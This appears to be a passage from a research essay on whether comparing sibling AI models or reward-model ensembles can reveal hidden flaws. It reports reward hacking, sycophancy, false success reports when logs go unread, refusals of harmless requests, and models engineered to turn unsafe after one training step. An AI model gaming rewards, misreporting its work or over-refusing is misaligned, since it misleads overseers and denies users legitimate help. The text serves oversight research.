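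The larger T5 model was trained on the same preferences as the smaller models, so it might have shared their errors. To check, the researchers also used PaLM 2, a Google language model that had not been trained on the reward data, to compare answers. Its judgments broadly confirmed the advantage of ensembles but showed more reward hacking than the T5 model's scores had. With best-of-n sampling, ensembles built from different bases had a significant advantage over ensembles of siblings on summaries, but not on helpful replies.

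### Errors on which every member agreed

Eisenstein and colleagues then examined the assistants' answers for habits that reinforcement learning had exaggerated. They found five that the ensembles had not prevented, even though the members had different bases.

In the helpfulness data, about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers contained lists. After reinforcement learning against the ensemble, roughly 50% of the assistant's answers did. Its Reddit summaries copied much longer passages from the posts and doubled in length, although the preferred summaries in the training data were only slightly longer than the rejected ones. In the factual task, the assistant wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers. With fewer specific claims, a summary is less likely to contradict the article, so the assistant can earn a high factuality score with a less useful summary.

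The researchers also trained an assistant against each member separately, and the same habits appeared. But the share of lists rose to about 50% with only three of the five members, so a developer who compared the five assistants might have noticed that habit. Disagreement among the reward models did not protect the ensemble, because its combined score still favoured lists.

Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensemble members make similar errors when answers are unlike the training data. Ensembles tend to measure uncertainty well near the boundary between answers people prefer and answers they reject. Optimisation can move the assistant's answers far from that boundary, into a region where every member extends the same pattern too far. The researchers base this explanation on earlier work on ensembles, including that of Lakshminarayanan and colleagues.

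A penalty for disagreement may not be enough when reward models share an error. Suppose three models add 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 points for every 100 extra characters. For an answer with 1,000 extra characters, the mean bonus is 10 points and the standard deviation is about 0.8, both ten times as large as at 100 characters. Subtracting the standard deviation still leaves about 9.2 points, so the longer answer wins, because all three models reward length and differ only in how much.

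Separate pretraining runs did not remove these errors, so the pretrained weights of a single base cannot be their only source. The members still shared the same fine-tuning data, architecture and general collection of web text. The experiment doesn't show how much each contributed, but the preference data are a likely source of the bias towards length. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) reports that a rule favouring longer answers reproduces about 57% of the human choices in two large preference datasets. Optimisation can turn this weak tendency into a strong one.

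### More and less favourable results

Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, reached a more favourable conclusion using only reward models fine-tuned from the same base. They trained five on identical data with different seeds. A much larger reward model supplied the preference labels and later scored the results. In some experiments they reversed 25% of the labels to simulate disagreement among people.

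The best-of-n tests used up to 12,500 answers. Under two cautious rules, taking the minimum of the ensemble's scores or subtracting a multiple of their variance from the mean, the true score never declined as the number of answers grew. The ensembles' final scores were up to about 30% higher than the average for single models with clean labels, and up to about 75% higher with noisy ones. The plain mean did not prevent a decline when the labels were noisy. In reinforcement learning, the two cautious rules also needed a small penalty for moving away from the starting model. With a penalty weight of 0.01, they prevented the decline without a notable loss of performance. A single reward model needed a penalty 20 times as large, which made the final assistant considerably worse.

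They also measured disagreement directly. During reinforcement learning with noisy labels, variance among the members grew about 2.5-fold when the assistant optimised their mean, but only by about 20% when the score included a penalty for variance. This is good evidence that assistants exploit errors specific to one sibling and that penalising disagreement can discourage this.

The design made shared errors less likely to count against the ensemble, though. The larger reward model set the standard for a good answer, so if it favoured long answers, siblings that learned the same preference were counted as correct. The reversed labels were random, so they did not consistently favour any feature such as length or lists. Human judgements, by contrast, can contain consistent biases that every sibling can learn. Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and then looked for habits that people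 would recognise as faults, so their experiment could reveal errors that Coste and colleagues' could not.

An earlier study, *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models* (Gleave and Irving, 2022), found that disagreement among siblings was a poor guide to error. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned ensembles from one base to judge summaries. Each member had its own random final layer and its own random selection of the training data. They first used the ensemble for active learning, repeatedly choosing one comparison from 16 for a person to label. Choosing the comparison on which the members disagreed most worked no better than choosing at random.

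That could have meant that the disagreement was uninformative or that all the comparisons were about equally useful. To find out which, Gleave and Irving trained a reward model on the full dataset and treated its predictions as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels based on those predictions and compared each ensemble's disagreement with its actual error. The rank correlation was 0.25 with three members and reached at most 0.36 with 42, so disagreement accounted for at most about 13% of the variation in error.

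Gleave and Irving suspected that the ensemble members were too similar because they all came from one base. Starting from a good base reduces the amount of human feedback that a reward model needs, but staying close to that base limits how much the members can differ. Eisenstein and colleagues' results support this, since separate pretraining increased disagreement and made the ensembles more reliable, though it did not fully solve the problem. Gleave and Irving thought that ensembles with thousands of members might work, since the correlation was still rising at 42 members, but even these would miss an error that all members shared.

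### What has changed since then

Ensembles are still the most common way to measure a reward model's uncertainty, according to *RewardUQ* (2026). Many researchers now use versions that need less compute because the members share most of their weights. Some add several small output layers to one network, while others give each member its own LoRA matrices. *UMM-RM* (2025) cites a comparison in which LoRA ensembles resisted reward hacking better than ensembles that differed only in their output layers. Researchers also still use separate models fine-tuned from one base, such as the three reward models in *Pessimism's Paradox* (2026), which were trained from the same 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen model on random resamples of the data.

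These designs save computation but also give the members more in common. In its own comparison, *RewardUQ* finds that the model's size and starting point matter most, and that earlier researchers would often have done better to start from a model already trained to predict rewards. Doing so improved the study's overall measure of accuracy and calibration. However, it may make shared errors harder to detect, because every member starts with whatever preferences the earlier reward training produced.

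Other researchers avoid ensembles. *Uncertainty-Aware Reward Modeling for Stable RLHF* (2026) trains one reward model to give a range for each score and calibrates the ranges on examples with known labels. This takes less compute than training several models, but the calibration is normally guaranteed only when new answers resemble those examples, and reward hacking moves the assistant's answers away from them.

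*Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence that reward models inherit preferences from their base models. It compared ten leading reward models built on Meta's Llama or Google's Gemma, having each score every word in its vocabulary as an answer to questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Llama-based models gave relatively higher scores to words about individual achievement, and Gemma-based models to words about relationships. In one pair from the same developer, trained on the same preference data, the Llama version favoured variants of "Freedom" and the Gemma version variants of "Love".

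The researchers found the same difference in the word probabilities of the original Llama and Gemma models. It persisted when they trained their own reward models on both bases with identical data and settings. Neither preference is necessarily a flaw, but models post-trained from Gemma would probably share its preference.

Some faults appear in models built on different bases, but to different degrees. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models from three model families for sycophancy, here meaning a preference for whatever answer the user suggests. On questions from MMLU, a general knowledge test, the models switched from a correct judgement to the user's wrong suggestion between 22% and 55% of the time. Two models built on Llama did so 24% and 50% of the time, so having a Llama base did not determine how sycophantic they were. Comparing the five models would show that some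 were worse than others, but the developer would need the correct answers to discover that even the best one gave in 22% of the time.

Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, prove that scores alone cannot reveal this kind of shared error. A score is the sum of an answer's true quality and the model's error. If all the models give an answer 1.5 points, its true quality could be 1.5 with no error, or 0 with a shared error of 1.5. No calculation on the scores can distinguish these two cases, so the developer needs outside evidence about quality, such as a human judgement or an automatic check of the answer.

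They also estimate how much information additional models provide. If J models make errors of equal size with an average correlation of ρ, they are worth as many independent models as this formula gives:

effective number = J / (1 + (J − 1)ρ)

In one of Afrin and Shihab's experiments, four reward models were equivalent to about 1.5 independent ones. By this formula, this implies an average correlation of about 0.56, and even an unlimited number of such models would be equivalent to only 1.8. The true correlation may be lower, because they measured errors against another learned model, and they show that noise in that model's scores looks exactly like an error shared by all the reward models being tested.

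In a second experiment, five reward models chose among 32 answers to each of 120 school mathematics problems. Together they chose correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than single models did, with a 95% interval from 0.3 to 5.8. None of the more elaborate rules for combining their scores reliably chose better answers than the plain mean. The assistant that wrote the answers got only 3% of them right, so the experiment could have missed a modest advantage from the more elaborate rules. Still, the result agrees with Eisenstein and colleagues' finding that the choice of rule matters little.

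### From reward models to whole assistants

Coste and colleagues' sibling reward models had errors of their own that the others could expose, which suggests that comparing sibling assistants would catch some faults even when they share a base. But the assistants would probably also share faults that come from common training data, and changing the base may not remove these. If the developer uses the same reward model in every run, each run also trains its assistant towards that model's errors. If the reward model overrates long summaries, for example, all the siblings could learn to write overlong ones.

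Comparing the models with something outside the group can still reveal a shared fault, as with Fraser and colleagues' fine-tuned models. Eisenstein and colleagues recognised the excessive lists and length by comparing the assistants' answers with the preference data and with the assistants' earlier behaviour.

Disagreement may be harder to find among assistants than among reward models, because optimisation searches for a reward model's errors automatically. Asking sibling assistants a fixed set of ordinary questions involves no such search, so an overseer would have to look deliberately for prompts on which they behave differently. The faults in these experiments were also common, whereas a hidden flaw may be rare.

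An ensemble of reward models can also use disagreement without anyone knowing which member is wrong. It lowers the score of an answer that its members score differently, and the assistant learns to write something else. Assistants produce different texts and actions, which a developer can't simply average, so someone has to decide whether a difference is harmful. A larger model could help with that decision in experiments on small assistants, as it did for the small reward models, but the developer of the most capable assistant has no larger model to use.

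## What agreement and disagreement tell an overseer

A developer who compares sibling assistants may or may not find an unexplained difference. How much either result should change an overseer's estimate of the probability of a hidden flaw depends more on how many flaws the siblings share than on how many siblings there are. A small probability model shows why, using illustrative numbers that don't come from any published study.

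### A model with three kinds of pipeline

A training pipeline here means one base model and one post-training recipe. Suppose 5% of pipelines produce a particular flaw in every run, 65% never produce it, and the remaining 30% produce it with probability 0.2 in each run. A single run then has the flaw with probability 0.05 + 0.30 × 0.2 = 0.11.

Now suppose that the developer trains k siblings and that her tests always reveal a difference if there is one. The siblings agree if all of them have the flaw or none of them does. Bayes' rule gives the probability that they are flawed, given that they agree:

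P(flawed | k runs agree) = (0.05 + 0.30 × 0.2ᵏ) / (0.70 + 0.30 × (0.2ᵏ + 0.8ᵏ))

The numerator covers the two ways to get k flawed siblings. Either the pipeline always produces the flaw, or it sometimes does and happened to do so k times in a row. The denominator covers every way to get agreement. The 0.70 stands for pipelines that always or never produce the flaw, so their siblings cannot disagree.

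| Number of runs | Probability that they agree | Probability of the flaw if they agree | "Sometimes" pipelines exposed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.110 | 0% |
| 3 | 0.856 | 0.061 | 48% |
| 5 | 0.798 | 0.063 | 67% |
| 10 | 0.732 | 0.068 | 89% |
| No limit | 0.700 | 0.071 | 100% |

Agreement among three runs nearly halves the probability of the flaw, and agreement among more runs doesn't reduce it further. By then, almost all the remaining flawed pipelines are ones that always produce the flaw, so their models agree no matter how many siblings the developer trains.

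The figure even rises slightly after three runs. Pipelines that sometimes produce the flaw can still agree by luck, nearly always because every run came out sound, and these cases lower the figure. More runs reveal disagreement in these pipelines and remove them from the agreeing group, so the pipelines that always produce the flaw make up a larger share of what remains. The figure approaches a limit of 0.05/0.70, or 0.071. The extra runs are still useful because they expose more of the pipelines that sometimes go wrong, but agreement among ten siblings is no more reassuring than agreement among three.

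Disagreement is more informative than agreement. If five siblings disagree, the pipeline must sometimes produce the flaw, and one picked at random has a 30% chance of having it.

In each row of the next table, a single run has the same 11% chance of being flawed. How much an overseer can learn from agreement depends on how much of that 11% comes from shared flaws and how much from run-specific ones.

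| Pipelines that always produce the flaw | Pipelines that sometimes do | Probability of the flaw after five runs agree |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50% | 0.015 |
| 5% | 30% | 0.063 |
| 10% | 5% | 0.103 |

Agreement among five siblings is strong evidence of safety if most flaws are specific to one training run, but almost no evidence if most flaws are shared. The proportion of shared flaws probably varies with the kind of flaw. Gaps in refusal training seem to be mostly shared, since siblings from one base fail on nearly the same jailbreaks. Nobody has measured the proportion for flaws that no test has found.

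The model's results also depend on the tests being perfect. If the tests reveal a real difference only 30% of the time, five runs expose 20% of the "sometimes" pipelines instead of 67%. Finding no difference then lowers the probability of the flaw only from 0.11 to 0.098. So when five siblings agree on ordinary prompts, an overseer learns very little about a flaw that such prompts seldom bring out.

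### Independently written programs that failed together

Software engineers faced the same problem decades ago. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, the versions run side by side, and a vote decides the output. The method should be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Some engineers also proposed it as a low-effort way to test software whose correct output is hard to work out. They would run two versions on a large number of inputs and accept the output whenever the two agreed.

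In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They note that two earlier experiments counted outputs as correct whenever both versions agreed, and so could have missed any error the versions shared.

Nine students at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a program from the same specification. The program reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor at a missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other. Each program had to pass 200 tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

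Most of the programs were very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the inputs. To find out how often independent programs would fail together, Knight and Leveson calculated

P(two or more fail) = 1 − P₀ − P₁

where P₀ is the probability that no program fails on a given input and P₁ is the probability that exactly one does. Both follow from the programs' individual failure rates. For a million inputs, the formula predicts about 126 on which two or more programs fail. The actual number was 1,255, which is about 100 standard deviations too many. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once.

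The students had made the same mistakes. Four of them compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong results in borderline cases because computers round numbers. More than one overlooked the case where three points lie on a straight line. This made one program fail 231 times and another 37 times, and the first failed every time the second did. A shared flaw can therefore look like a difference between versions if it is easier to trigger in one of them.

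About half of the faults involved two or more programs. Knight and Leveson suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, or that testing removes the unusual mistakes and leaves the common ones. The second explanation would make comparing assistants less useful for finding flaws, since developers also test heavily beforehand.

Supporters of N-version programming replied that better development methods would have prevented the result. *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* answers that a NASA group later reached the same conclusion with 20 programs written by a more disciplined method. Knight and Leveson also found that different mistakes, sometimes in unrelated parts of the code, can make programs fail together if they affect the same inputs. So even when two sibling models' flaws have different causes, an overseer can't conclude from this that the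 models are independent.

Knight and Leveson showed that calculations assuming independent failures overstate reliability. They cautioned that their result concerned one small program and did not show that redundancy is useless.

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. Five coding tools running models from several companies wrote programs in three languages from the original specification. Of the 69 attempts, 48 passed the 200 tests. Two or more of these programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. In 121 of the 210 pairs in which both programs failed at least once, the two failed on exactly the same inputs. The most common cause was drawing the circle through three points instead of the smallest circle that contains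 them.

In both experiments the versions had less in common than sibling models do. In *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026) measured how much the source of the versions matters. They had 12 language models solve 224 programming problems and simulated votes among the solutions. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement that independent failures would have allowed, but only 27% when all three came from the same model. Voting among five programs from the same model achieved 24%. Failures also overlapped more on unusual inputs, such as the largest values a problem permits, than on ordinary ones.

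Siblings should do somewhat better than the 24% suggests, because they share only part of their training, whereas several answers from one model share all of it. But the part siblings share is the longest part of their training. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues estimate that two models whose training separates with only a tenth of the run left have about 82% less spread than independent runs would.

### Retraining until the runs agree

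A developer who finds a difference may be tempted to rerun the training until it goes away. Suppose she trains sets of five siblings, using new seeds each time, and stops at the first set whose members all agree. In the model, a pipeline that produces the flaw 20% of the time needs about three sets on average, and the final set is sound 99.9% of the time. Over all pipelines, the probability of a flaw falls from 0.11 to just over 0.05.

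That improvement comes entirely from reducing the risk of run-specific flaws. More than 99% of the remaining risk comes from pipelines that always produce the flaw, whose models agreed on the first attempt. If the developer took the final agreement as proof of safety, she would be most confident of having ruled out the flaws that her procedure could not affect.

Retraining works here only because most runs are sound. Rerunning until the siblings agree makes the more common outcome almost certain. If the pipeline produced the flaw in 80% of its runs, the same procedure would end with five flawed siblings 99.9% of the time, while a single run would have a one-in-five chance of being sound.

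She could also change the recipe after each disagreement. If every new recipe is drawn independently from the three kinds of pipeline, the first set of five that agrees is flawed with probability 0.063, as in the table. This is worse than reseeding the old recipe, because each change is another chance to pick a recipe that always produces the flaw.

### When the odd one out is sound

The same asymmetry affects any rule based on trusting the majority. When five siblings disagree, most of them are sound in 91% of cases if each had a 20% chance of the flaw, but most are flawed in 91% of cases if each had an 80% chance. The overseer could see the same four-to-one split in either situation, so she can't tell from the split alone which group has the flaw.

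Voting helps when most versions are right about most inputs. Ron and colleagues formed every possible group of three from their 48 programs and counted the inputs on which at least two of the three failed. The average fell from 387 failures for a single program to 131 for a group, and the worst case fell from 10,469 to 419. This is their main argument for using several programs despite the shared mistakes. But the 95th percentile hardly changed, falling from 429 failures to 419. Voting removed mistakes made by only one program in a group, but not those shared by at least two.

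Post-training can give most siblings the same flaw, for example when an automatic check rewards false test reports. If only one sibling reports honestly, it is the outlier and may also have the lowest score. A developer who discards outliers, or keeps only the sibling with the best score, would lose the only honest one. Disagreement is a reason to examine both groups, starting with the behaviour that would do more damage if it were the flaw.

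### Differences that are not flaws

Under the model so far, every difference between siblings means that at least one is flawed. Real assistants also differ by chance, in style, and on questions with several acceptable answers. For the argument's third premise to hold, the overseer must recognise these differences as false alarms.

Suppose harmless differences alone would raise an alarm for half of all pipelines. With five siblings and tests that reveal 30% of real differences, only about 11% of alarms would be due to a flaw. If the overseer could filter out most harmless differences, so that they raised an alarm for only 5% of pipelines, that share would rise to 56%. Separating harmless differences from flaws more accurately can therefore help as much as improving the tests.

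Chance is the easiest source of disagreement to deal with. If two identical models each misbehave in 5% of their answers to a prompt, and the overseer takes 20 answers from each, there is a 46% chance that one model misbehaves at least once and the other never does. Five siblings form ten pairs, so comparing every pair on 1,000 prompts takes 10,000 tests. At a 5% false-alarm rate, these would produce about 500 alarms even if all five siblings were identical. Repeating the test with new answers on just those 500 would leave about 25, and repeating it again would leave one or two. Real differences will mostly show up again, provided that the samples are large enough.

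Differences of style don't go away with more samples, because the models really do differ in style. An overseer can have a judge model ignore layout and compare only what the answers claim or do, but this can also hide a flaw. The lists and long summaries that ensembles of reward models encouraged were stylistic, but they were also signs that training had rewarded the wrong thing. It is safer to group the stylistic differences and look at a sample from each group before setting that group aside.

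The hardest cases are questions of value. If two sibling models give opposite advice on a moral dilemma, the developer may never have decided which answer she wants, and the disagreement can show her that her instructions don't settle the question.

### Disagreement as a test of the written rules

Anthropic has used disagreement among models as a signal of hidden flaws. Several AI companies train their assistants to follow a written specification, a document of principles such as "assume best intentions" and rules about dangerous requests. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for situations that such documents fail to settle.

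The researchers started from a list of 3,307 values that Claude, Anthropic's assistant, had expressed in real conversations. They drew 150,000 random pairs of values and had language models write requests in which the two values conflict. One request asked whether an internet company should charge poor rural customers less than rich urban ones, which sets social equity against business effectiveness. After removing near-duplicates, the researchers had more than 300,000 requests.

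Twelve models answered each scenario. Five were from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, one from Google and one from xAI, so they did not share a base. A judge model rated how strongly each answer favoured each of the scenario's two values, from 0 (strongly opposed) to 6 (strongly in favour). The disagreement score was the standard deviation of the 12 ratings for whichever value divided the models more. At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 scenarios, and the models diverged widely in more than 70,000.

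The researchers then checked the five OpenAI models' answers against OpenAI's published specification. Three judge models, each given the full specification, assessed every answer, and an answer passed if at least two judged it compliant. The table gives the results for 1,000 scenarios of each kind. The middle row can be calculated from the other two.

| Result for the five OpenAI models | Random scenarios | Wide disagreement among all 12 models | Wide disagreement among the five OpenAI models |
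|---|---|---|---|
| All five comply | 76.1% | 39.3% | 17.9% |
| Some comply and some don't | 22.8% | 57.1% | 77.0% |
| None complies | 1.1% | 3.6% | 5.1% |

Wide disagreement among the five models was a good warning that at least one answer was faulty. At least one model broke the rules in 82% of these cases, compared with 24% of random scenarios. The other 18% were false alarms by the standard of the written rules. In one, all five models refused to explain how to make a firearm from household items, but only some suggested safer ways for the user to protect themselves. The judges passed every answer because the specification doesn't say how helpful a refusal should be.

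The researchers were most interested in the last row, the share of scenarios in which none of the OpenAI models complied with the rules. It rose from 0.7% where those models disagreed least to 9.7% where they disagreed most. The researchers argue that varied answers should include at least one that follows the rules, so if every answer fails, the rules are probably at fault. The cases they read support this. Some requests for risky information had possible research uses, so a model that answered broke a safety rule and a model that refused failed to assume good intentions. The rise may also have a simpler cause. Scenarios that divide the models tend to be difficult, and difficulty makes every model more likely to fail, even where the rules are clear.

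Overseers should also look into disagreement because it can reveal a flaw that the models share. All five models trained on the same document, which contained a contradiction, and they disagreed because each resolved it differently. A shared cause stays hidden only when it affects every model in the same way.

In one scenario, a shared cause led all the OpenAI models to refuse to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. The judges held that this broke the specification's rule about presenting any point of view on request. Someone might well prefer the refusal, and the researchers treat it as a conflict between that rule and the models' commitment to accuracy. Comparing the models could not have raised the question of whether they should have refused, because they all gave the same answer.

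Outliers were also informative, though some were more permissive than the other models and some more cautious. The researchers called a model an outlier when its rating differed significantly from those of at least nine of the other 11. xAI's Grok 4 was an outlier most often, partly because it answered requests that the others treated as harmful. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came next, partly because it refused harmless requests. In another case, the larger models refused an ordinary request for code that used the "unsafe" feature of the Rust programming language, while smaller models correctly treated it as harmless.

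These results apply only partly to siblings. In a blog post with the same title as the paper, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) warn that differences in pretraining data and training methods, as well as gaps in the rules, may explain why the models diverged. Siblings share their pretraining, so they would probably disagree less often, but any disagreement would have fewer possible causes. The scenarios were also chosen to provoke conflict, so the rates are weak evidence about ordinary use.

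The judges were a further source of error because they agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.42, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Claude Sonnet 4 flagged 48% of the answers, while the other two judges each flagged about 36%. A developer who uses a model to sort harmless differences from flaws will therefore get results that depend on which model is the judge.

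### What to do after a flag

Suppose the overseer is investigating the one sibling in five that falsely reports success when told that nobody will read the logs. She first samples more responses to the same prompt to rule out chance. She then changes one detail at a time, such as the sentence about the logs, the kind of program or the wording of the request, to find out what triggers the false report. Once she knows the trigger, she can test any model for the same flaw, without siblings to compare.

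The overseer should run the new test on all five siblings, including the four that looked honest. The same fault may be easy to trigger in one sibling and hard in the others, as with the students' programs that failed 231 and 37 times. If stronger hints that nobody is watching make all five report success, the flaw is shared, and the original disagreement only showed where to look. That is the best result the comparison can produce, because it reveals a flaw in models that seemed to have none.

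A person then has to decide whether the behaviour is wrong. This is easy for a false report. When both answers are defensible, the developer can check them against the written rules. If the rules permit both, she can accept the difference or make the rules more specific. If the rules permit neither, she needs to correct them before anyone retrains a model on them.

She can trace the cause to learn what to repair. Siblings that differ only in seed have the same data, so the data alone won't explain why one of them went wrong. She can compare copies saved during training to see when the behaviour appeared, then read the tasks and rewards from just before that point. In the example, this would lead her to the faulty automatic check, which every sibling's training had used. Sometimes the cause lies outside the models. Claude Opus 4 refused a request for a study plan in synthetic biology that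 Claude Sonnet 4 answered, and Zhang, Sleight and colleagues attribute differences of this kind mainly to a separate safety filter that Anthropic had added to Opus.

The developer could skip all this and release one of the honest siblings. That may avoid the flaw for now, but the training recipe still produces it in some runs, so the next version of the assistant, which will come from another run, could have it.

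### Training siblings to agree

Since disagreement is a warning, a developer might try to train it away, for example by fine-tuning every sibling on the answer most of them gave. This can reduce the risk when most runs are sound. In the model with three kinds of pipeline, making every sibling copy the majority of five would lower the probability of the flaw from 0.11 to 0.067. But if the "sometimes" pipelines produced the flaw in 80% of runs, the same training would raise the probability from 0.29 to 0.33.

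In both cases the comparison stops working. Agreement is evidence of soundness only because siblings with run-specific flaws would probably have disagreed. Once training rewards agreement, sound and flawed siblings agree equally often, so the overseer learns nothing from their agreement. The siblings may also agree only on prompts like those used in training and still differ in situations nobody compared.

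In *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment*, Africa and Mani (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute studied consistency training, a related method that makes one model agree with itself. In a typical version, the model writes several answers to a question, a program picks one by some measure such as the model's own confidence, and the model trains on that answer, so nobody has to supply the correct one. They fine-tuned open models with 7 to 70 billion weights to have one of four flaws, which gave 108 test models, and applied seven kinds of consistency training.

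The effect depended on the flaw. Emergent misalignment fell in 72% of runs and reward hacking in 63%. Reliance on misleading clues in restaurant reviews fell in half, as it would by chance. Sycophancy, here meaning confirming a user's wrong arithmetic, fell in only 25%, so it usually got worse. Africa and Mani argue that a sycophantic model does much the same thing every time, whereas reward hacking takes many forms, so pressure to be consistent would reinforce sycophancy but weaken reward hacking.

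In a control experiment, the researchers trained some of the models on a single answer that each model had generated per question, with no selection. This reduced reward hacking and emergent misalignment about as often as consistency training did, but left sycophancy almost unchanged. The improvements therefore seem to come from training on the model's own answers, while selecting consistent answers accounts for the increase in sycophancy.

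This is only indirect evidence about siblings, because each model learned to agree with itself, not with other models. Most of the increase in sycophancy also occurred in base models. In Llama models already post-trained as assistants, which are closer to siblings, the average change was close to zero. The experiments didn't include a model that deliberately hides its aims, though Africa and Mani expect such a flaw to be coherent, like sycophancy. If they are right, training for agreement would tend to preserve the kind of flaw an overseer would most want to find.

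Ordinary training can also remove disagreement without removing error. *Epistemic Uncertainty Is Not the Reducible Kind* (2026) proves that if the training objective has a single best solution and training continues long enough, every member of an ensemble converges on that solution, however much remains unknown about the right answer. In a simple linear model with more weights than training examples, the members keep disagreeing, but the amount depends on how widely their starting weights varied. A developer could therefore increase the disagreement without increasing what is unknown about the right answer.

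An overseer who wants to use disagreement as a warning therefore has to keep training from removing it. She can compare the sibling models before any step that rewards agreement, and keep the comparison prompts out of the training data. She also has to avoid choosing training recipes by how well the resulting siblings agree, since that selects for agreement just as rewarding it in training would.

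## Comparing the internals of the models

The argument's second premise is that a difference between siblings shows up in something the overseer measures. So far, she has mostly measured what the models write. But two models can give the same answer to every possible prompt and still behave differently after a little more training, so she may also need to compare their internals.

### Same outputs, different reactions to training

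Bakman, Yaldiz and colleagues (2026), in *Hair-Trigger Alignment*, prove that no test of a model's outputs can guarantee its behaviour after even one further training step. Their proof concerns the end of a network, simplified to two layers that each multiply their input by a matrix:

f(x) = W₂W₁x

Suppose two consecutive layers compute W₂W₁x, where x is the signal from the earlier layers. For any invertible matrix A, we can replace W₁ with AW₁ and W₂ with W₂A⁻¹. A⁻¹ and A cancel, so the new network gives the same output as the old one for every input. But each layer's training step depends on the other layer's weights, so the same training example changes the two networks differently.

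An example in which W₁ and W₂ are single numbers shows the effect. One model has W₁ = 1 and W₂ = 1, and another has W₁ = 10 and W₂ = 0.1, so both multiply their input by 1. Each is then trained for one step on an input of 1 with a correct output of 2, using half the squared error as the loss and a step size of 0.1. The first model's output for that input rises from 1 to 1.21, and the second's rises to 11.01.

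With full matrices, someone who knows the coming update can choose A so that the updated model gives a forbidden output of their choice, even if the training examples are harmless. The proof assumes a single numerical output, squared error and a step that changes only the last two layers. The model must make some error on the new examples, or it would not change. The combined signal from those examples also can't be at right angles to the forbidden input, or parallel to it after the first layer.

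Comparing outputs can't distinguish such models, however many prompts the overseer tries. Each answer has the same probability under both models, so their spread and BALD score are exactly 0.

Bakman and colleagues also trained Llama-3.2-3B and Mistral-7B to behave well at first but badly after one further training step on 32 ordinary instruction examples. On one set of harmful requests, the altered Llama model answered safely 95% of the time before the step and 9% afterwards. The original Llama model answered safely about 97% of the time both before and after. When the step used school mathematics problems instead, the altered model still answered safely 92% of the time.

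The researchers made these models fragile on purpose, and the models' outputs did not exactly match the originals'. They don't claim that ordinary training produces such models, and *LLM Misalignment Can be One Gradient Step Away*, a post about the work, calls this unlikely. An overseer who is still worried could give every sibling the same small update and compare them again, but the mathematics result shows that the update she picks could reveal nothing.

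### Weights, paths and activations

An overseer with access to the weights can compare models directly. Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025), in *The Butterfly Effect*, use several measures. The simplest is the distance between the weights. If θ and θ′ are lists of all the weights in the two models, it is:

‖θ − θ′‖ = √Σ(θᵢ − θ′ᵢ)²

Another measure follows the straight line between the two sets of weights. The researchers mix the weights in different proportions and check whether the mixtures perform worse than the models at the ends:

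barrier = maximum over t of [ℓ(tθ + (1 − t)θ′) − tℓ(θ) − (1 − t)ℓ(θ′)]

Here ℓ is the loss on the training data, and t runs from 0 to 1. If the barrier is close to zero, researchers call the models linearly connected and treat them as variants of one solution.

Centred kernel alignment (CKA), which *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019) introduced, compares activations. The researcher gives both models the same inputs and records one layer's activations in tables X and Y, with one row per input. The matrix K = XXᵀ then has an entry for every pair of inputs, which shows how alike the first model's activations are for those two inputs. L = YYᵀ does the same for the second model. *RL's Razor* (2025) gives the formula as:

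CKA = ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ / (‖K̄‖ ‖L̄‖)

The bars mean that K and L are computed after subtracting the average activations. ⟨K̄, L̄⟩ is the sum of the products of matching entries, and ‖K̄‖ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. CKA is 1 if both models have the same pattern of similarities between inputs and close to 0 if the patterns are unrelated. Kwok and colleagues convert CKA to an angle, so that a larger number means a larger difference.

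The two one-number models show how far these measures can diverge. The barrier in the table is for an input of 1, for which both models give the correct output of 1.

| Measure | Result for the two models with identical outputs |
|---|---|
| Distance between weights | 9.0 |
| Barrier | 2.05 |
| CKA of the activations between the layers | 1 |

The barrier is high because averaging the two models' weights gives 5.5 and 0.55, which multiply the input by about 3 instead of 1. CKA is 1 because the second model's activations are ten times the first's, and CKA doesn't depend on overall scale. Two models can therefore behave identically despite a high barrier, and may respond differently to training even when their CKA is 1.

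### Tiny changes early in training

Kwok and colleagues measured how easily training diverges. They made two copies of a network, slightly changed the weights of one, and trained both on the same data in the same order. With no change, the copies ended up identical. In a small image classifier trained from scratch, changing a single weight at the start produced a barrier. Small changes made after the first 0.5% of training had much less effect.

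Fine-tuning a pretrained network is far more stable, though the weights still drift apart. In one experiment, researchers fine-tuned copies of a pretrained image classifier on a new set of pictures. Changing the weights by 0.001% of their initial size led to a final distance of 39.4 between the copies, and a change a thousand times larger led to 40.4. The barrier was zero to two decimal places in both cases. An overseer who looked only at the distance would think the copies had learned different things.

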